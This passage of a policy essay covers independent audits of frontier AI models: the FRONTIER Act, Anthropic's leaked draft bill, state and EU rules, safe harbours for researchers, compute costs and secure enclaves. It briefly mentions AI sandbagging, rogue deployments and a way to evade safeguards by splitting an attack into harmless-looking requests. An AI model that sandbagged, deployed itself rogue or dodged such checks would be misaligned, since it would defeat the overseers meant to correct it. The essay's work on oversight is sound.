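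A more direct test of competence would be to give prospective auditors a mix of models with and without planted flaws, and publish how many they classify correctly. The sandbagging game suggests that even good teams would find this difficult. Passing wouldn't prove much about an auditor's ability to find natural flaws, but it would be hard to recommend an auditor that couldn't find any planted ones.

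The accord followed another voluntary arrangement for frontier models, which the government and leading companies agreed on in August. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the August arrangement's rules were not public. Outsiders who don't know a standard can't judge whether an evaluator applied it properly.

### Bills before Congress

The FRONTIER Act is the leading candidate for a federal law that would make audits compulsory. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July with support from both parties. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), it would require independent audits, risk-management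 plans and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size. OpenAI supports the audit requirement, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports.

The bill's prospects are uncertain. Duball describes Congress as deadlocked and Trump as opposed to federal legislation. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

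Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight starts too late without truly independent verification and records made as events happen. The point about records is a good one, because an auditor who arrives a year later can't recover reasoning that nobody saved. The Hugging Face investigators could reconstruct the attack because OpenAI had kept the agents' transcripts, and Anthropic found its fourth break-in only because it still had the logs from January.

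In October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress. The draft would also require outside evaluators to assess companies for catastrophic risk. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and a developer could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

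Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act differ mainly in who can be an evaluator. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that evaluators could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft, whereas the FRONTIER Act has standards and licences. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never add standards later. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects auditors would then compete to offer the least demanding audit at the lowest price. He reasons that if a $30,000 checklist and a $500,000 investigation both satisfy the law, a developer that only wants to comply will buy the checklist, and firms that do thorough work will lose business.

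One argument against licences is that the field is small and its methods are unsettled. The paper by Brundage and colleagues estimates that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside assessment of frontier AI, and nobody yet knows which methods will still work in two years. A badly written licence could keep out newcomers with better tools, including the kind of small groups the separation claim is meant to help. But a regulator could set a light requirement and change it as methods improve. Anthropic's draft excludes that option, which seems hard to justify in such a young field.

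Evaluators would also have limited influence under the draft. They would have to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. To block a model, the department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The department would have to make its own case, and the court would not have to defer to the evaluator's opinion. Many important findings wouldn't meet the threshold for reporting. For example, METR's warning that robust rogue deployments would become much more plausible within months probably wouldn't count as an imminent risk.

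TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* quotes an Anthropic spokesperson calling the draft "sensible policies", but nothing Anthropic told TechSpot settles this. The company has since promised to rewrite the wording that overrides state laws and has suggested that later proposals will address some other criticisms. Hashim is very critical of the draft overall but thinks it improves on the FRONTIER Act in some areas, including companies' security and the risks of automated AI research.

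The arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | What the evaluator examines | Who learns the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study of four companies | METR and each company, by agreement | METR, mostly from donations | Internal models, chains of thought and some company information | The company; the public, without some confidential details |
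| White House accord | The company | The company | Its safety controls | A committee of its board |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The company, from evaluators that certify themselves | The company may pay | Models and practices that could cause a catastrophe | The Commerce Department, if a risk is imminent |
| Proposal by Brundage and colleagues | Undecided, but companies shouldn't shop for lenient auditors | Undecided, but preferably not the company | Depends on the assurance level | The board in full; the public in summary |

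METR's voluntary study compares well with the two formal arrangements on payment and publication, but METR cannot make a company take part. A law that required companies to take part but left everything else to the developer would resemble the usual system in Gujarat.

### State and European rules

California's SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large developers to describe publicly how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to hire any. The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would override SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315. If a weak federal audit rule replaced these state laws and the Commerce Department had no power to strengthen it, fixing it would take another act of Congress.

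The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a developer that follows it is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that developers that sign the Code must undergo independent external evaluations, including after a model is on the market. Many had signed by then, but Meta and the Chinese developers had not.

The duty applies only if a developer can find qualified evaluators. This exception is reasonable, since a developer can't hire evaluators when none are available, but it makes the rule weakest when evaluators are scarce. A developer that wants to avoid scrutiny also has little reason to search hard. Training more evaluators, or giving existing ones tools that let them do more work, would strengthen the duty without changing its text.

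### What tool builders need besides audits

An audit rule helps the auditors a developer hires, but it does little for a university group trying to build a better overseer or a researcher who wants to test a company's safeguards without asking first.

Some tests only work if the company doesn't know about them. For example, someone planning a cyberattack might split the work into harmless-looking requests and send them from several accounts. To test whether a company would notice, researchers have to do the same, which may break the terms of use. If they ask for permission and the company exempts their accounts from its usual checks, the test can't show whether those checks work. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest that a lack of legal protection may hold back this kind of work more than a lack of special access. A safe harbour would provide that protection through a promise, by law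 or by contract, that researchers who follow agreed rules won't be sued or banned. The rules would need to cover what researchers may attempt, how soon they must report a weakness and when they may publish it.

Contracts can also make it harder to build overseers. Suppliers of commercial models commonly forbid customers to train competing models on the outputs. An overseer hardly competes with a chatbot, but it may compete with a supplier's own monitoring tools, and a small group can't afford a legal dispute over whether it does. Much of the training data for specialised overseers has come from commercial models, so a clear exception for oversight research would be valuable. Without one, the safest course is to use an open-weight model whose licence allows training on its outputs, even if the data is somewhat worse.

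Brundage and colleagues also want developers to promise not to view, keep or train on an evaluator's private questions without consent. Evaluators can hide distinctive phrases in their tests and later check new models for signs that they were trained on those tests. METR, Transluce and several other groups founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. It has published a standard, AEF-1, as a baseline for agreements with developers, so that each evaluator doesn't have to negotiate alone with a much larger company.

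The cost of computing is the next constraint. The main training run for Transluce's 30-billion-parameter overseer would take about 125,000 chip-hours if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and would cost roughly $310,000 at a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. The experiments that produce its training data could cost around $2.7 million at the same efficiency, if all of them needed as much computation as the sandbagging check. A well-funded non-profit could raise that much, but few university departments could, and either would also have to pay for failed attempts.

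Publicly funded computing would help, even on a smaller budget than a frontier developer's. SB 53 set up a group to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute. A public cluster would be most useful for oversight research if it also stored the results of experiments on popular open-weight models, so that many groups could train overseers on those results without paying to rerun the experiments.

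Public computing can't provide access to closed models. Brundage and colleagues describe several ways for developers to give auditors access without handing over the weights, such as having them work in the company's offices or on monitored devices. Companies considering a merger already use similar arrangements, called "clean rooms," to show each other confidential information.

A newer option is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. The developer loads its model's weights and the auditor loads its test questions, and neither can see what the other loaded. Both can check that the chip is running the program they agreed on, and the enclave releases only the agreed results. OpenMined, which makes software for this purpose, has tried it with Anthropic and UK AISI on Nvidia chips, though only with small models that were not in commercial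 use.

Enclaves work well for tests that an auditor can write in advance, such as running a probe on a model's activations. They are less suited to open-ended investigation, in which the auditor uses each result to choose the next test, because both sides would have to approve every new program.
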